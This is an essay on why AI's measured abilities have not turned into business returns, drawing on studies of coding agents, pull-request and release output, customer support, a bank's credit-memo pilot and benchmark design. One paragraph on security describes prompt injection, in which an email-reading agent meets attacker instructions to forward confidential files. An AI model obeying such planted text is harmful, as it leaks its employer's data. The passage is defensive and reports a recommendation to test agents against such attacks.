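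Regulatory approval is weak evidence that an AI device benefits patients. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of 1,430 AI devices reached the US market through a streamlined process, in which a company shows that its product is similar to one already on sale. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) found peer-reviewed publications for only 12 of the 1,357 devices in the study. Three had been evaluated for effects on patients, such as deaths or returns to hospital.

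Even an accurate success story may not show what caused the improvement. A factory that installs an inspection camera may improve its lighting and retrain its staff in the same month, so any of the three changes could explain a drop in defects. The study of mammography clinics is more convincing because it included clinics that hadn't bought the software, and the researchers counted the cancers doctors found rather than the marks the software made.

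## Text-based work as a comparison

Computer code, customer emails and credit reports consist almost entirely of text. If weak vision were the main obstacle to business use of AI, firms should have deployed AI quickly for work on these texts and be earning clear returns from it. Programmers did take up AI quickly and now produce much more code, but the gain that reaches customers is much smaller. In customer support the measured gain is modest, and in banking the best available pilot didn't measure the gain properly.

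### How many organisations have scaled coding agents

A coding agent writes, runs and corrects code with little supervision. Tinkoff and colleagues report that in McKinsey's survey of May and June 2026, about two in ten respondents said their organisation was scaling coding agents. The share was 31% at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Among all respondents, 47% said their organisation was scaling chatbots. Many organisations write little software of their own, so the rate among those with large programming teams is probably much higher than two in ten.

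Thirty-two per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing itself with coding agents. Software engineering is also among the three functions where respondents most often credit AI with raising revenue.

Very large gains are still unusual. McKinsey's *Beyond the copilot* describes a survey of 334 product and engineering leaders. Only 25% of those at director level or above said that more than a quarter of their teams had at least doubled their productivity. That is a demanding standard, since a company where every team worked 50% faster wouldn't meet it.

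### A company that doubled its pull requests

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed each month within a year. The company set no limit on their use of AI tools.

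The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level as use increased. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, so AI may or may not have caused it. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only 14% and 18%. Neither result clearly rules out zero, though these methods tend to understate an effect that grows over time.

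Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise. But a count of pull requests doesn't measure the new code's value to the company or its customers.

Code review became the bottleneck. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. AI reviewers took over much of the checking. The steady revert rate suggests that quality didn't collapse, but it doesn't count faults that nobody has found yet.

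AI's benefit also depended on the age of the code. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. Old and new code are both text, so vision can't easily explain the difference. Older code may depend on decisions that nobody wrote down, or AI may work better with newer programming languages.

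Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. This was still modest next to a programmer's salary. He and his colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable case, so most firms should expect a smaller gain.

### Where the gain disappears before release

Customers benefit from new code only when a company releases it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

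They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone. The table adds up the effects of all three. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a numbered version ready for users.

| Output per developer | Multiple of the level before AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
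| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The steep drop after the first row may partly reflect wordy code, because agents often use more lines than a person would, but wordiness can't explain the later drops. Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%, although the release figure leaves out agents that work alone, which can't publish a release themselves. Between a commit and a release, people have to review the changes, combine them, test the product and decide that it's ready.

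Demirer and colleagues fitted an economic model in which each stage needs both the output of the stage before and human effort. They found that one can hardly replace the other. With their best-fitting values, and with human effort held constant, each stage follows

y = (0.75x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

where x is the multiple by which the previous stage's output has grown and y is the multiple for the stage itself. Autocomplete led developers to write about 3.3 times as much code. The formula then predicts 1.55 times as many changed files, close to the measured 1.51. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise that figure only to 1.59. Four stages later, releases would be up by about 9%.

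Agents have done better than that because they also take over parts of the later stages, such as opening pull requests. The model is very simple, and its two fitted values come from only five measurements, so the 9% is an illustration and not a forecast. But it explains how a tool could write unlimited good code and still change little for customers.

App stores show a similar loss. Developers published about 100,000 new iPhone apps a month by April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 before the AI agents of 2025. Yet each month's new apps together collected roughly the same number of ratings in their first three months as before, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may not have time to discover them. The data don't cover software that companies build for their own use, where finding an audience is less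 of a problem.

The two software studies disagree about why the gains grow. Demirer and colleagues credit better models, because the effect of Claude Code rose sharply after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. The study by He and colleagues found that developers' gains grew as they used AI more, and that AI users gained no more than non-users after the release of any of three new models, including Opus 4.5. The comparison with non-users is weak, since only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last of these releases. If experience matters most, companies will need time to benefit even from models that are already good enough.

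### Customer support and bank lending

Much of customer support is reading messages and writing replies. In a field study that Ali and colleagues cite, support workers with AI help resolved 14% more issues per hour. Less experienced workers gained the most, according to research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond that He and colleagues cite.

A 14% gain is useful but could easily go unnoticed in a company's accounts. The company could handle the same number of issues with about 12% fewer hours. If support made up 5% of its costs, total costs would fall by 0.6%, before paying for the AI. Most such studies used early chatbots, so newer models might do better, especially if they resolve issues without a person. But an AI that handles customers without a person needs permission to issue refunds or change accounts, which makes its mistakes more expensive.

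In finance, Ali and colleagues ran a pilot at a global bank in which a model helped analysts write credit memos. A credit memo sets out whether the bank should lend to a company. Analysts uploaded the company's filings, brokers' research and the bank's own figures, and the model drafted one of the memo's 13 sections, with citations. The analyst then edited the draft.

Human graders found that 1.6% of the sentences from Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3.2% of those from Meta's Llama 4 made claims that the permitted sources didn't support. Both rates were below the bank's 5% target for wider use. Gemini did worse in a separate step that checked drafts against the bank's credit policy, where it found 80% of the required items and Llama found 95%.

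These are good results for models that are now old, and they involved real lending documents. But the bank didn't time the analysts with and without AI, so it's unclear whether the system saved work. Nobody recorded how many sentences the graders checked, either. In the same bank's project to rewrite procedures, the estimated effort fell by nearly 90%, but nobody checked whether the new versions were accurate. If a rewrite left out a regulatory step and no one noticed, it could cost the bank far more than it saved.

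### Obstacles that need no images

Even a low error rate can be a serious problem in lending. If unsupported sentences occur independently at a rate of 1.6%, a 60-sentence section has about a 62% chance of containing at least one. Ali and colleagues estimate the errors that remain after review as

error rate × (1 − share of errors the reviewer catches).

They suspect that reviewers catch fewer than 70% of the errors in fluent drafts with citations, though they haven't tested this. Even if reviewers caught 70%, a bank producing 1,000 such sections a year would miss almost 290 unsupported sentences. Most would be harmless, but one could misstate a borrower's debt.

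The bank would be responsible for such a mistake whether a person or an AI wrote the sentence. Banks also have to satisfy supervisors about the models they use, which requires evidence and documentation as well as a good system. Preparing that evidence and documentation takes time even when the AI makes few mistakes, and a better image reader would not make it faster.

Security is another obstacle. An agent that reads incoming email may encounter instructions hidden by an attacker, such as an order to forward confidential files. The agent receives both this order and its employer's request as text, so it may confuse them. A firm can reduce the danger by limiting what the agent may open, send or change, but this also limits the work it can do. Ali and colleagues therefore recommend that firms test agents against such attacks before letting them act alone.

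AI can also lack information that any employee would have. This could explain the difference between old and new code at the software company, and the earlier finding that Claude couldn't write a newsletter article to a researcher's satisfaction even after 40 comments. Better access to a firm's records would help, but employees also know things that aren't recorded anywhere.

The software company took ten months to reach its target and had to rebuild its review process along the way. That delay resembles the productivity J-curve, in which gains come only after a firm has reorganised. Chatterji and colleagues found that US public companies that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise were larger and spent more on research, sales and administration than those that did not. Such firms may have more of the staff and systems needed to reorganise, or they may have more office work for AI to do.

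### Benchmarks that are easy to grade

Both the tests and the businesses contribute to the gap between test scores and business results. Epoch AI's April 2025 essay *The real reason AI benchmarks haven’t reflected economic impacts* suggests that researchers underestimated how fast AI would improve. Few people working on language models in 2016 expected the models to do economically useful work, so researchers may have deliberately chosen cheap, simple tasks as rough stand-ins for real ones.

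Even the newer tests favour work with clear instructions. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* notes that AI now seems able to do some software tasks that might take people weeks. These tasks have very precise specifications, so an agent can keep trying and measure its progress. An employee who has to find out what a client wants can't measure progress this way.

Existing benchmarks also leave out much of what people do at work. According to *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, a summary of research on tests for agents, GDPval covers 47.8% of work activities, the most of any single benchmark. All the benchmarks in the comparison together cover only 56.5%, so a firm can't use them to judge how well AI does the other 43.5%.

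Ali and colleagues put much of the blame on how firms measure AI performance. Firms often set a pass mark after seeing the results, leave out the sample size or trust one AI's grading of another without checking it. In one of the bank's three projects, the original plan was for a model to check its own answers for invented claims. Under the proposed system, EnterpriseVal, the people responsible for a project agree in advance on two pass marks for each measure. The AI must reach the lower one for any use and the higher one for wide use without extra controls. A high score on one measure can't make up for failing another.

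This would help firms avoid bad deployments and defend good ones, but it requires a lot of grading. To tell an accuracy of 85% from one of 80% with reasonable confidence, a bank would need to check about 196 items for that measure alone. A small firm may never do this, so its doubts about AI could persist even if the AI were good enough. And if AI saves a firm nothing, better measurement would only narrow the 95% confidence interval around zero savings.

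*Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) calls the difference between tests and real work a "messiness tax", which may reduce the length of task that AI can handle by a roughly fixed factor, even as models improve. Naam's comparison put benchmark-based time horizons at 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, real work would lag the tests by about a year and a half if that factor were right and stayed fixed, but both assumptions are uncertain.

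### The early lead of coding

Much of this is compatible with the visual explanation. Returns from text work can be slow even if visual work has the same problems as well as the difficulty of interpreting images. As the visual explanation predicts, programmers adopted AI first and fastest, and they have some of the largest measured gains. Firms that work with drawings and machines have adopted it more slowly.

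But nearly all the other explanations also predict coding's lead. Code is also highly structured, and AI developers have plenty of it to train on, as Demirer and colleagues point out.

Law would be a fairer test, but the official surveys don't show how fast lawyers have adopted AI. When Mertens and colleagues tested AI on written tasks, experienced workers accepted only about half of its answers in law, so text-based work isn't necessarily easy for AI.

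Software work is also partly visual. Somebody has to look at a phone app to see whether a button covers a word or an animation stutters. AI's poor vision could explain part of the loss between writing code and releasing it, but it could hardly explain the doubled load on reviewers, who mostly read code, or the weaker gains in old projects.

### How much of the gap remains without images

Most of the gap between AI's abilities and its business results would probably remain if all work came as text. In software, the percentage increase in releases was only a sixth of the increase in commits, most likely because people have to review, test and approve the code. The bank's models wrote mostly accurate text, but the bank couldn't show that they saved time.

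Firms use AI mainly for writing and other office tasks, yet most of McKinsey's respondents report no contribution to profit. AI's failure to read a floor plan can't explain why a firm makes no profit from the emails and reports it already produces with AI. It might explain why the firm uses AI for so little else, especially where written work also involves visual steps. Such narrow use can bring only a small return, so part of the missing profit could still be due to AI's weakness at visual work.

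No study has yet measured the size of that part. Measuring it would take a comparison like the one at the software company, but with architects or building inspectors, whose work depends on drawings and photographs. If their output rose much less than programmers' after both groups adopted AI, and a model with better vision closed most of the difference, poor vision would explain much of the shortfall in those jobs.
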